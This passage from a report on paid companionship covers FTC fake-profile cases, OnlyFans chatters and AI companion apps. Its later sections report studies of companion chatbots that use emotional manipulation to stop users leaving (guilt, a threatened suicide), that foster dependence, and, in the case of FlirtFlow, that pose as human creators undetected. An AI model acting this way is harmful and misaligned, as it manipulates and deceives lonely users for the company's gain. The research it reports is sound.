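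The rest of the case went on for three more years. By May 2025 both sides were preparing for trial, and Match had asked the judge to exclude evidence about the claims he had already dismissed, according to the court record on PacerMonitor. Match and the FTC settled that August for $14 million, less than 2% of what the FTC had once sought.

The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) required Match to explain the conditions of its "six-month guarantee", which promised a free extension to customers who had not met "someone special". Match also had to make cancellation simple and stop locking out people who disputed a charge. The order does not address Match's advertising of messages from suspected fraudsters, and the FTC's announcement of the settlement left those claims out when it summarised the 2019 complaint.

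### Anonymous questions

The same method also works outside dating. NGL, an app launched in 2021, let people post a link on social media inviting their followers to send them anonymous messages. A typical prompt was "If you could change anything about me, what would it be?" Many users were teenagers. According to a complaint by the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney, the app failed to attract much interest, so in 2022 the company began using software to send users its own messages, including "are you straight?" and "I know what you did."

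Users wanted to know which of their friends had written the message. NGL offered to tell them if they bought NGL Pro for up to $9.99 a week, or about $43 a month, well above JDI's highest price. Buyers got only hints, such as the time of the message and whether the sender had an iPhone. When users complained, executives laughed off the complaints and called them "suckers".

A JDI subscriber could at least write to the site's real members. NGL's customers paid to learn who had sent them a message, but the company did not name the sender even when that sender was a real person, and messages written by its own software had no human sender.

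NGL settled in 2024 for $5 million, of which $4.5 million was for customers. The settlement covered claims about the fake messages, children's data and the company's assertion that AI filtered out bullying. It barred NGL from misrepresenting who had sent a message and from offering the app to anyone under 18.

A year later, the Justice Department sued the maker of a similar app, Sendit, after a referral from the FTC. The complaint alleged that the company, Iconic Hearts, had sent users fake messages such as "would you ever get with me?" and then sold them a "Diamond Membership", also at up to $9.99 a week, to find out who had asked. Buyers who had received a fake message were allegedly given false information about the sender. In 2022, more than 116,000 users reported that they were under 13.

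The government alleged that sending these messages to children and teenagers was unfair as well as deceptive. The argument that customers could have avoided the harm by not buying is weaker when the customer is a child and the company invented the reason to buy. But the unfairness claim depends on the company having lied, so it offers limited guidance for products whose makers tell users the truth.

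The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the FTC had copied its allegations from the NGL complaint without offering facts showing that Sendit had sent fabricated messages, according to MLex's *Sendit messaging app moves to dismiss US FTC's COPPA lawsuit* (2026).

### Which facts decided the cases

| Case | Who produced the messages | What the customer paid for | Result |
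|---|---|---|---|
| JDI Dating | JDI's software | Answering an admirer | $616,165 settlement |
| Ashley Madison | The company's staff and software | Writing to a woman | Settlement of about $1.66 million, which also covered data security |
| Match | Outside fraudsters, whose messages Match advertised | Reading or answering a message | Judge dismissed the claims about these messages; $14 million settlement of other claims |
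| NGL | NGL's software | Learning who had sent a message | $5 million settlement, which also covered children's privacy |
| Sendit | The company, according to the complaint | Learning who had sent a message | Company asked the court to dismiss the case |

The FTC got settlements over fake messages when a company had written the messages itself, passed them off as coming from a real person and charged customers to respond or learn more. In the Match case, the agency could point to a false identity and unusually detailed evidence about payments, but the company had not written the messages. Who wrote them seems to have mattered more than how strongly the lie was linked to the sale, since the FTC settled with JDI without having published payment figures comparable to Match's.

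These cases are weaker precedents than they may look. JDI, Ashley Madison and NGL all settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC was right about them. The one judge who ruled on a contested claim about false admirers rejected it.

The British and EU ban on traders posing as consumers is, in principle, a more direct way to act against fake profiles, because an authority does not have to show that the pretence led anyone to pay. It would probably not have helped against Match, because the people posing as ordinary members did not work for the company.

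A case like JDI would probably fail against a company that openly sells its AI companion as software, even if it charges users when they want to reply. The precedent applies much better to a dating site that lets language models pose as members. Goldman expects many more such lawsuits, from people who thought they were talking to a human.

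## Selling the next step: webcams, locked messages and hired chatters

Webcam and paid-message sites generally have real performers, so they have less need than dating sites to invent people. They let customers in for little or nothing, then charge for the next step, such as a private show or unlocking a video. A customer can make many of these purchases in one evening without leaving the conversation. On some sites, though, the person urging him to buy is not the performer, and several customers have sued over that.

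### Tokens, tips and private shows

On a typical webcam site, anyone can watch a performer's public room for free. Viewers who want her attention buy tokens, the site's currency, and give them to her as tips. She may set a target and promise something more explicit once the viewers' combined tips reach it. A viewer can also pay for a private show, usually by the minute.

Tokens make the price harder to see. Suppose a site sells 100 tokens for $11 or 1,000 for $90, and a private show costs 60 tokens a minute (these prices are invented). Twenty minutes use 1,200 tokens, which cost $108 at the lower rate and $132 at the higher one. The screen shows only tokens, so the viewer has to remember what he paid and work out the cost in dollars during the show. If he has 40 tokens left, he doesn't have enough for another minute and must buy another pack or leave them unspent. By contrast, American 900-number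 services had to state the cost at the start of the call.

Tips have no fixed price and mostly buy attention. A performer may thank a tipper by name in front of the other viewers, but he will probably have to tip again to keep her attention.

Paying to be noticed is also common outside pornography. *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025) is a study of VTubers, livestreamers who appear on screen as animated characters. Their viewers can buy privileges such as a highlighted username or a message that stays pinned for longer. Companies have invented and promoted these characters since the format's early days, and two agencies own the most profitable ones. Viewers pay even though they can see that the character is animated, although a real person behind it can read their messages.

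### Crescent Publishing and the "free tour"

A free offer can also be a way to get a customer's card number. Crescent Publishing Group, which published *High Society* magazine, and its affiliates ran playgirl.com and many other pornography sites that advertised "free tours" but required visitors to enter a card number first. The companies told visitors that the card "will not be billed" during the tour and that the number was for verifying their age, according to Judge Kaplan's opinion in *F.T.C. v. Crescent Pub. Group, Inc* (2001).

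The FTC and New York's attorney general sued in August 2000. In its *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2000), the FTC alleged that the companies charged many of these visitors $20 to $90 a month and also billed people who had never visited the sites. Charges for the site Climax appeared on card statements under names such as "Hoot Owl, Inc." and "Knock Knee, Inc." Customers who called the number on the statement often got a busy signal or no answer, and some cancelled their cards to stop the charges.

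The sites took in about $188 million between 1997 and October 1999, three-quarters of it in the last ten months. Customers got back roughly 35% of the sales, or about $66 million, as credits or chargebacks (payments a bank reverses after a cardholder disputes them). The regulators alleged in their complaint that the companies kept changing their billing names and banks to avoid Visa's fraud detection, and began processing payments in Guatemala in October 1999. Visa stopped accepting their transactions in April 2000, four months before the regulators went to court.

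The court then barred the companies from billing anyone for their websites unless they first obtained a $10 million bond. In November 2001 they settled for $30 million without admitting the allegations, the FTC announced. The sum was more than the FTC got in any of its fake-profile cases, but only about a quarter of what the companies had kept after refunds and chargebacks. The settlement let them keep offering free tours if they clearly told visitors when the tour ended and how to leave without paying. They also had to get a customer's authorisation before charging a card, and post a further $2 million bond before marketing adult entertainment online again.

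Xpics Publishing, which settled with the FTC in July 2000, had used the same method as Crescent. It offered "free" viewing and trials of 30 or 90 days, and asked for cards as proof of age. Both cases concerned hidden charges. A site that openly gets customers to store their cards, then sells them one small purchase at a time, is much harder to challenge.

### Subscriptions and locked messages

OnlyFans works in this second way. In 2018 Leonid Radvinsky, who owned the webcam site MyFreeCams, bought 75% of the company for $30 million, according to Lampoon Magazine's *What do young creators do for a living?* Fans pay a creator about $5 to $50 a month, though some accounts are free. Subscribers can exchange messages with the creator, send tips and pay to unlock particular photos and videos. OnlyFans keeps 20% of what fans pay.

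If a fan pays $10 for a subscription and then unlocks five videos at $20 each, the creator earns $88 from him that month instead of $8, and OnlyFans earns $22 instead of $2. The subscription mostly draws him into a conversation where she can sell him other things, and both she and the platform earn more if he buys them.

Some customers spend large sums. Reuters reported that Melinda Lam, a pharmacist in Colorado, was having chemotherapy when a card payment for her son's karate lessons failed. She found at least six cards at their limit and nearly $40,000 missing from the family's savings. Her husband eventually spent $135,000 on OnlyFans creators. At the highest subscription price, $135,000 would pay for 2,700 months, so most of it probably went on purchases made after he had subscribed. The therapist and author Rob Weiss, quoted in Newser's *'Kinder, Nicer' OnlyFans Upends Ordinary Lives*,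 blamed the ease of paying, since customers enter their card details only once.

In a proposed class action separate from the suits about chatters, customers accuse OnlyFans of breaking a California law by not saying clearly that subscriptions renew until the customer cancels. A lower court threw the case out, but an appeals court reversed that ruling on 30 June 2026, according to Riverfront Times' *OnlyFans is Being Sued Over Auto-Renewals. Creators Should Pay Attention* (2026). The appeal did not establish that OnlyFans broke the law.

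### How chatters sell

A popular creator gets more messages than she can answer. Alanya, a former paralegal, told the journalist Sophie Peachey that she could earn her old annual salary in a month on OnlyFans and was hearing from up to 70 people a day. She signed up with a management agency that supplied chatters. Peachey's *Sex workers, ‘chatters’ and the dark art of deception on OnlyFans* (2024) describes agencies that keep accounts running day and night by hiring in several time zones. *The labor market for OnlyFans chatters* (2024) quotes an undercover report in *Wired* that called the subscriber's online girlfriend "a rotating cast of low-wage workers".

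Peachey used a false profile to obtain one agency's 77-page manual for chatters. It described the typical customer as a man of 30 with a busy job, no time for friends and no success with women. The agency told chatters to make him hope that he could still find a real girlfriend. The manual supplied answers for suspicious fans: a model who was online at 4am could not sleep, and one who would not make a personal video had roommates who might hear. The agency also promised to teach chatters a kind of hypnosis that would make the fan "emotionally addicted". That sounds like salesmanship, but it shows that the agency wanted fans to become dependent.

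A former chatter at another agency, whom Peachey calls Rob, said his managers threatened to sack anyone who brought in less than £80 an hour in tips. After OnlyFans' cut, that left £64 for the creator, the agency and the chatter. Peachey spoke to chatters in developing countries who earned as little as $1 an hour, and *'Icky and heartbreaking'*, a BBC report, describes one who earned less than $2 an hour. Rob's managers could measure the money each chatter brought in, whereas phone-sex companies had judged operators by the length of their calls, a rough guide to income.

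Rob's team used the word "husbands" for fans who had fallen in love with a model and expected to marry her. Some sent their entire wages. The team noted how much each man earned, when he was paid and how much to take from him.

These notes would be useful to a seller even if the man knew who was writing to him. The chatters used what he had told them in confidence to time their requests for money, and a chatbot that stores its user's payday could time its requests the same way without claiming to be human.

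Bjorn Olsen, who runs a different agency, defended the trade. He told Peachey that subscribers still get the model's content and the attention they signed up for, just not from the person they think. He doubted that anyone could believe a model with hundreds of subscribers was awake and chatting around the clock. His argument has some force for a customer who only wants the videos. But one of Alanya's subscribers had paid for her attention and never received it. He flew to Scotland, hired a car and drove 400 miles to her area, hoping to meet her, because chatters had been telling him she loved him.

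Creators do not always control what agencies do in their names. Alanya said she would never have let things go so far with that subscriber. Rob's manager told him that one creator believed her account was making £50,000 when it was making £200,000. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Rebecca, a creator from South Wales, said she feared her agency would lock her out of her account. She alleged that after she changed her login details, the agency sent masked men to attack her at home.

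By 2024, some agencies had begun to replace their chatters with chatbots. Reuters' *AI bots talk dirty so OnlyFans stars don’t have to* (2024) reported that NEO Agency used a chatbot called FlirtFlow for perhaps half of its roughly 70 creators. Luc Jaris, the agency's chief executive, said the software starts with small talk to find out where a fan lives, why he hates his boss and what his dog is called, because the agency could not otherwise connect with him or get money out of him. He thought it worked best on accounts too busy for even 14 chatters, and that fans of smaller accounts were more likely to become suspicious.

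OnlyFans bans creators from using AI chatbots to write messages. Botly, an Australian company, charged $15 a month for software that drafts replies. Its founder argued that this avoided the ban because a person still had to press "send". Jaris said FlirtFlow could send messages by itself without OnlyFans noticing.

### What the plaintiffs in N.Z. v. Fenix allege

In July 2024 a group of subscribers sued Fenix International, which owns OnlyFans, and several management agencies in a federal court in California. One of the agencies, Unruly, already faced similar accusations from two former employees, who said in a 2021 lawsuit that their jobs required them to "intentionally lie to, dupe, and mislead fans", according to VICE. Unruly denied it.

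The N.Z. complaint describes much the same system that Peachey found. Agencies allegedly gave chatters scripts like those used in call centres, with set steps for getting as much money as possible from each fan. Customer-tracking software let a team share one creator's account and recorded each fan's personal details, conversations and purchases, so a chatter starting a shift could continue where the last one stopped. If a fan asked whether he was really talking to the creator, the chatter would say yes, according to *OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid ‘Chatters’*.

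The plaintiffs say OnlyFans knew or should have known about the practice, because it could see creators' accounts logged in from several distant places and had received complaints from fans. They also point to tools that OnlyFans provided, including an analysis of how much each fan spent and a feature for leaving notes between shifts. They argue that OnlyFans had a reason to tolerate the practice because it took 20% of the proceeds. The company has said that agencies work for creators and have no connection with OnlyFans.

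OnlyFans first tried to have the case moved. Its terms of service require customers to sue in England or Wales, but in April 2025 Judge Fred Slaughter refused to enforce that requirement against Californians because it would weaken their right to bring class actions. The three plaintiffs from outside California did not succeed in challenging the requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025).

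### The two rulings

On 12 December 2025 the court dismissed the complaint but let the plaintiffs rewrite it. On 19 May 2026 it ruled on the new version, with these results:

| Claim | Defendant | Result in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Racketeering | OnlyFans and the agencies | Dismissed for good |
| Video privacy | OnlyFans | Dismissed |
| Video privacy | The agencies | Can go ahead |
| Breach of contract | OnlyFans | Mostly dismissed for good; plaintiffs may rewrite two theories |
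| Fraud | OnlyFans | Dismissed for good |
| Unfair competition and false advertising | The agencies | Dismissed, but plaintiffs may rewrite it |

Section 230 barred the racketeering and video privacy claims against OnlyFans because both would have held the site liable for carrying or failing to police messages from chatters, who were not its employees (Tushnet, *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*, 2026). The racketeering claim also failed because the plaintiffs had not shown meaningful coordination between OnlyFans and the agencies, according to *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026).

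Section 230 did not protect OnlyFans's own statements. The site invited fans to subscribe with the promise "Direct message with this user", and its stated values included fostering "authentic relationships". The court accepted that the site might have to moderate messages to keep such promises. But the duty came from the promise, and OnlyFans could presumably have avoided it by promising less. The judge in the Match case had not distinguished a company's own words from its users' messages.

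The plaintiffs overcame Section 230, but the terms of service were an obstacle to their contract claim. The court held that "Direct message with this user" was not part of the contract because the terms, by their own wording, were the entire agreement. Fans also could not rely on the separate terms for creators, which require creators to be individuals and to keep their accounts secure, because those terms expressly gave no rights to anyone else.

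One promise in the terms did help the plaintiffs. OnlyFans had agreed to provide its service with "reasonable care and skill", and they argued that a careful company would have acted on simultaneous logins from distant places. Section 230 did not bar this theory, but the court rejected two other versions of it. The court would not hold OnlyFans responsible merely for allowing agencies to impersonate creators, because that would require it to monitor them. The plaintiffs also had not explained how the spending analysis and shift notes made the scheme possible, or shown that OnlyFans had designed them for it. An ordinary business might want both tools, so the plaintiffs would need evidence of how chatters used them.

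The fraud claim failed partly because OnlyFans had disclosed in writing that third parties might be involved and that it could not control how others used fans' material. Federal courts also require fraud plaintiffs to specify which misleading statement each of them saw and relied on, and these plaintiffs had not done so. A fan who has exchanged thousands of messages over several years may struggle to identify the sentence that persuaded him to pay.

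The surviving claim rests on the Video Privacy Protection Act and has little to do with false affection. The Act forbids companies that supply videos from knowingly revealing what an identifiable customer has watched. Goldman reports that in December the court found that a username did not identify a fan well enough. In the new complaint, the plaintiffs said that fans had given their full names and sent photographs of their faces, and that agencies let chatters see these alongside the videos each man had requested. The court had also rejected a wiretapping claim in December, because chatters read the messages after they arrived and the law covers messages intercepted on the way.

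The plaintiffs' lawyers had also damaged their own case. One of them used ChatGPT to draft briefs that contained invented citations, and did not check them. The court fined her $3,000 and her co-counsel's firm $10,000, and refused corrected versions.

Neither ruling decided whether chatters had written to these plaintiffs or whether OnlyFans knew about it, because at this stage a court considers only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if true. The agencies have therefore not been found liable under the video privacy law either.

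### The Illinois suit and the small print

Two men from Illinois, M. Brunner and J. Fry, brought a separate class action against OnlyFans' parent companies. Fry said he had joined mainly to have friendly conversations and share photographs of his cooking, and became suspicious when the messages contradicted each other. They also reasoned that a creator with 700,000 fans could not answer them all herself. Their complaint offered no proof that chatters had written the messages, according to 404 Media's *OnlyFans Sued After Two Guys Realized They Might Not Actually Be Talking*.

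The court did not decide that question. It enforced the clause requiring customers to sue in England, according to Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds* (2025). The California court, by contrast, had made an exception for residents of its own state. Few people would go to England to sue over the price of some messages, so a clause like this can end a claim that might have succeeded.

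Regulators would avoid some of these obstacles. The FTC is not a party to a site's contract with its customers, and it did not accept JDI's small print as adequate disclosure. The FTC would still have to deal with Section 230 if it sued OnlyFans over messages that other people wrote. The agencies look like an easier target, because their own workers write the messages and lie about who is writing, much as Ashley Madison's staff did.

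## How AI companions earn money and hold their users

An AI companion company invents its characters or lets users invent them. It therefore doesn't need a human creator whose name and photographs attract fans, as an agency does even when it replaces its chatters with software. The company usually offers some conversation for free, then charges for a more capable version of the character and for extras such as clothes and pictures, or shows the user advertisements.

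### What users pay for

On 30 March 2026 App Pricing Lab, a site that tracks app prices, recorded ten in-app purchases available in Replika. A monthly subscription cost $7.99 or $14.99, and an annual one $49.99 or $69.99. The differences may come from regional pricing or promotions. According to *Replika AI pricing 2026*, a guide by the software company eesel AI, Replika varies its prices by both and shows them only inside the app.

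Replika also sells two higher plans, Ultra and Platinum. On Apple's *Replika* page for Canada, Ultra cost C$114.99 a year in April 2026 and Platinum cost C$123.99. The other annual plans cost C$62.99 to C$99.99. Replika advertises Ultra as more emotionally intelligent and better at following the context of a conversation. Ultra subscribers can also save memories and see which ones the software is using.

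Some other apps charge similar prices. App Pricing Lab's *Character AI* page lists purchases at $4.99 and $9.99, and its *EVA AI Girlfriend to Chat With* page lists them at $9.99 and $47.99.

Replika subscribers can also buy packs of "gems", the app's currency, for $0.99 to $19.99. The app's shop sells clothes for the companion's avatar and furniture for its room. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) noted in *Playing Games with My Heart* that the avatar responds warmly when the user buys something for it. This resembles tipping a webcam performer, except that the money goes to the company rather than to a performer.

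Rauh and colleagues audited five of the most popular companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Each had its own currency, which obscures prices much as webcam tokens do. Linky let users spend its currency on random draws of cards, which the researchers considered gambling. Paradot charged more for white skin tones than for any other. It also told a tester that it was creating memories of their chats, then showed an offer to upgrade when the tester tried to read those memories.

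Linky, Paradot and Replika gave each relationship a level. Users raised the level by doing certain things in the app, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". HiWaifu also made money by showing a full-screen video advertisement every time the user opened a chat.

### What a conversation costs the company

A year of Replika at $69.99 costs the same as 35 minutes on a phone line that charges $2 a minute. Replika can charge so little partly because it does not have to pay anyone to talk to its users.

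Companion companies rarely publish what an hour of conversation costs them, but figures for Character.AI allow a rough estimate. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's account of a court declaration. If the company had about 20 million monthly users, as BEUC reports, that is about 50 cents per user per month. If the average user chatted for at least an hour a month, an hour cost the company at most about 50 cents, and probably much less.

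Even so, Character.AI lost money. Its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, or about 27 cents per user. Subscriptions brought in at most $2.8 million of that. If each subscriber paid $9.99 a month, there were at most about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of users. Each extra message costs the company very little, but giving messages away to millions of people is still very expensive.

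Character.AI, which has since filed for bankruptcy, sought other sources of income. It began showing advertisements in its app in mid-2025 and selling in-app purchases in early 2026. It also moved to cheaper computing and adapted openly available models instead of developing its own. Its computing bill fell to about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026.

### Why a flat fee rewards loyalty

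A company that charges a flat fee gains nothing directly from longer conversations. A Replika subscriber paying $14.99 a month brings in $14.99 if she leaves after the first month and $179.88 if she stays for a year. The revenue is the same whether she chats for ten minutes a day or five hours, but the five hours cost the company more. The cheapest customer to serve is one who keeps paying and hardly ever writes, while a phone line that charged by the minute would have earned almost nothing from that person.

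People who stop talking to a companion will probably cancel eventually, so the company has good reason to bring them back every day, even briefly. Replika, Linky and Paradot all gave users some in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Linky put this reward on the subscription screen, so users who collected it saw the offer again. As of June 2026, Replika's App Store page promotes "proactive check-ins", which happen without the user opening the app first.

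Memory gives users another reason to stay. The same page promises that Replika will remember the user's "people, plans, and goals", so she does not have to repeat herself. This is useful, and users complain when an app forgets what they have told it. But someone who has spent a year telling one companion about her family would have to start again with another.

Users can also become attached to how a companion treats them, which the company can change. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users reacted with something like grief, according to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025). If losing a feature distresses users this much, the company could presumably charge them a good deal to keep it.

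An app that sells advertisements, credits or extra messages has the same incentive as a paid phone line, because it earns more when people use it more. Character.AI was moving toward these sources of income in 2025 and 2026, partly because subscriptions did not cover its costs. A low flat fee may therefore be hard to sustain for a company with many free users.

### Beside the older trades

| | Phone lines with paid staff | Dating sites with fake profiles | Paid-message sites with chatters | AI companions |
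|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | An operator | Software or an operator | A hired worker using the creator's name | A language model |
| What the seller meters | Minutes | Months of membership, or credits | Months, tips and unlocked items | Months, often with credits, message limits or advertisements |
| Cost of an extra hour to the seller | About $15 in AT&T's transport fees, plus the operator's pay | Almost nothing for software, wages for an operator | Wages, sometimes as little as $1 | Computing, probably less than 50 cents for text |
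| What the customer believes | That a stranger is playing a part, or that another caller is on the line | That a local single is interested | That the creator is writing | Usually that it is software, though the bond may feel real |
| What is remembered | Probably little beyond what the operator recalls | Mainly the member's profile and joining date | Income, payday, purchases and confidences | Potentially everything the user has typed |

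A chatter paid $1 an hour is already cheap, so replacing one with software saves less on wages than it may seem. The larger advantage is that software can talk to every customer at once and be online at 4am without an explanation.

The other major difference is whether customers know they are talking to a chatbot, but some apps make this unclear. Linky let users message each other as well as AI characters, and its notifications did not clearly distinguish between the two. The researchers received dozens of notifications a day from the app, most of them suggestive. A Linky user may know that the app contains chatbots but not whether one sent a particular message. JDI's Virtual Cupids had the same problem.

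### Dark patterns in five apps

Rauh and colleagues recorded themselves using each of the five apps in November 2025. They created an account and a character, explored the free features, then bought in-app currency and a subscription and tried to cancel. All the researchers marked up the recordings of the first stage. For the later stages, two of them marked up each app's recordings separately, then compared their work.

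Researchers counted 276 dark patterns in AI companion apps, from 50 in Nomi to 63 in Replika. Of these, 87 involved missing or misleading information and 100 involved the way an app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The other 89 did not fit the researchers' categories. The main theme was getting users to pay. For example, most of the apps did not clearly explain how to unsubscribe.

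These totals are a poor guide to which app is worst, because an app with more screens gives researchers more to mark, and a badly placed button counts as much as a gambling game. The researchers also disagreed about some cases, including whether it was manipulative for a character to thank the user for a purchase. They used each app only briefly, from an account that described its owner as a man looking for women. They did not measure how the designs affected users, so the audit is better evidence of how companies try to make money from companions than of how well those methods work.

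The researchers also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Replika asked what was making them want to cancel "our chats". Nomi began with "Wait, please don't go!" and said the character would miss them deeply. HiWaifu described its character walking away, while Paradot sent only a picture of its character with a blank expression. Each companion gave a single reply, so another attempt might have produced different ones.

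### What happens when users say goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested how companions reply to goodbyes on a larger scale. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user in conversations with companions on six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and two people judged whether each one was emotionally manipulative.

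They found manipulation in 37% of the replies from five of the six apps. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. Including it lowers the overall share to 31%.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the character claimed it would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. These replies came after only four exchanges with a new user.

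The paper's abstract calls these real farewells, but no real user wrote them. In separate data from three chatbots, users said goodbye in only about 12 to 23% of actual conversations. They did so more often in longer conversations, so people who have been chatting for a while are the most likely to get a manipulative reply to a goodbye.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. The abstract mentions four experiments, but the text reports three. In the first, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Jessie replied with a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results of these two experiments.

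| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

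The paper's main finding is that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral reply sent almost no further messages. In absolute terms, the most effective message kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

The mention of one more thing worked mainly by making participants curious, and they did not report enjoying the conversation more. Some of the other messages made people angry, and they stayed to object. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. Many said so politely, even after the chatbot had refused to let them go.

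In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after conversations of five and 15 minutes. This suggests that its effect does not depend on attachment, though 15 minutes is hardly enough time to become attached.

The hint was also the safest tactic for the company. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply but were no more inclined to stop using the app, so it is unlikely to drive customers away. The clingier messages seem bad for business. The one that said Jessie needed the user kept people only 26 seconds longer and greatly increased their wish to quit, and a company that charges a flat fee earns nothing from the extra time.

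So at least some of these replies may be unintended. A model might produce them because it learned from fiction, because its training rewarded engagement or because a developer instructed it to, and De Freitas and colleagues do not establish which. Their experiments also used paid strangers and measured whether they intended to leave, so the results do not show how such messages affect an attached user who has subscribed for a year.

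### Partners who need attention

The best evidence on people in longer relationships comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026). Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. The researchers introduce the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface patterns that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to serve the product's interests instead of the user's.

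The definition does not require the user to believe anything false about who is speaking. One woman's companion kept asking whether she truly loved him or only wanted him to meet some need, and she kept swearing that she loved him. When another participant complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Like the woman, he responded as a considerate partner would, and tried to find out what was wrong.

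A third participant described how this could lead to a payment. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would "block" her and she had to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day, and a quarrel used them up quickly, so she had to pay for more. The old phone lines made money in a similar way. But this is one user's account of one app, and it does not show that anyone at the company designed the quarrels to sell messages.

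When a woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself if she left. She was frightened and reluctant to try another AI relationship. Another user had created the character, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness. The threat may therefore have come from the role more than from any plan to retain customers, though the company ran the service that delivered it.

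Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". Their interviews are better evidence that companions hold on to users than that they are designed to, because users can describe what a chatbot wrote but not why. Six of the 16 participants, including the man who was tired of studying, had their relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or other general-purpose assistants. Companies sell these assistants mainly for other purposes, so their similar behaviour suggests that holding on to users does not always come from a companion company's business model.

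The participants were also unusual because they had volunteered to discuss their relationships, and a few had already written about them in public. The study shows that these things happen but does not measure how often.

Nearly all of these users presumably knew they were talking to software, but some still thought of it as more than that. One man said he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but that he still felt she existed. A woman asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. When he said yes, she decided that he probably did love her.

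### Loneliness

The same interviews contain evidence that companions help people. One participant used Replika for support during her exams and deleted it afterwards, although its farewell made her hesitate. Another was autistic, and his companion claimed to be autistic too. He said the conversations helped his mental health and were worth the $40 he paid. A woman who felt lonely while travelling sent her companion a photograph of the place, and it replied as though it had been there on business. She knew it had made this up, but she no longer felt alone.

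Researchers also concluded from a controlled study that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard. In the study, which De Freitas and colleagues describe as earlier work, 314 people talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for 15 minutes a day over a week. De Freitas also led the study of manipulative farewells, so the evidence of benefit and of manipulation comes partly from the same research group.

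The loneliness study is weak evidence about the effects of using a commercial app for a year. It lasted a week, the researchers fixed the length of each conversation, and they presumably had nothing to sell. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial by Jiang and colleagues in which, for some groups, investing in a relationship with an AI took time and energy away from relationships with other people. They also cite research on Replika in which some users formed harmful attachments.

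These findings are compatible because a conversation can make someone less lonely tonight even if a habit of them can leave her with fewer people to talk to next year. Hours of use are therefore a poor measure of harm, as with Talkabout.

Flourish is some evidence that a company can offer comfort without trying to keep users from leaving. It was also the only one of the six apps in the farewell study that sold no premium extras at the time, so it had less to gain from keeping them. But one example is not enough to tell whether the difference came from its business model, its legal form or its developers' good intentions.

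### What the FTC asked

Much of this uncertainty is about facts the companies already have. In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to provide many of these facts. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to reply.

The order requires companies to give the price of every version of each companion product and the date of every price change. They must describe every way they make or plan to make money from each product, including subscriptions, advertisements, in-app purchases and the sale of user data. They must also report monthly revenue from each source, broken down by users' age group, and monthly profit for each product.

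The FTC asked companies for any research linking their income to measures of engagement, and for plans to make chat sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. It also asked them to describe features likely to have that effect, even if they had not designed them for it. This last request avoids the problem of proving intent, which limits the interview study.

The FTC also asked how many minutes people spend on each product per day and per month, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. The answers would show how much more time the heaviest users spend than the typical user. For revenue, the FTC asked only for totals by source and age group, which would not reveal whether a few customers are spending ruinous sums, as some have on OnlyFans.

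The seven companies own none of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, so the inquiry may reveal little about the smaller businesses that depend most on selling companionship. Such inquiries usually end in a staff report, often with recommendations, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The FTC does not appear to have published one yet. If it does, it will combine or anonymise the companies' confidential figures, so readers may not learn how much any one product earns from its most devoted users.

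## Saying who or what is on the other end

Most laws on AI companions start with disclosure, which costs companies little and is hard to object to. Twelve American states have passed laws on AI companions, and all 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The EU has a similar rule. Disclosure can correct a false belief about who is speaking, so how much good it does depends on how many customers hold that belief and whether they see the notice before they act on it.

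### Lessons from the older labels

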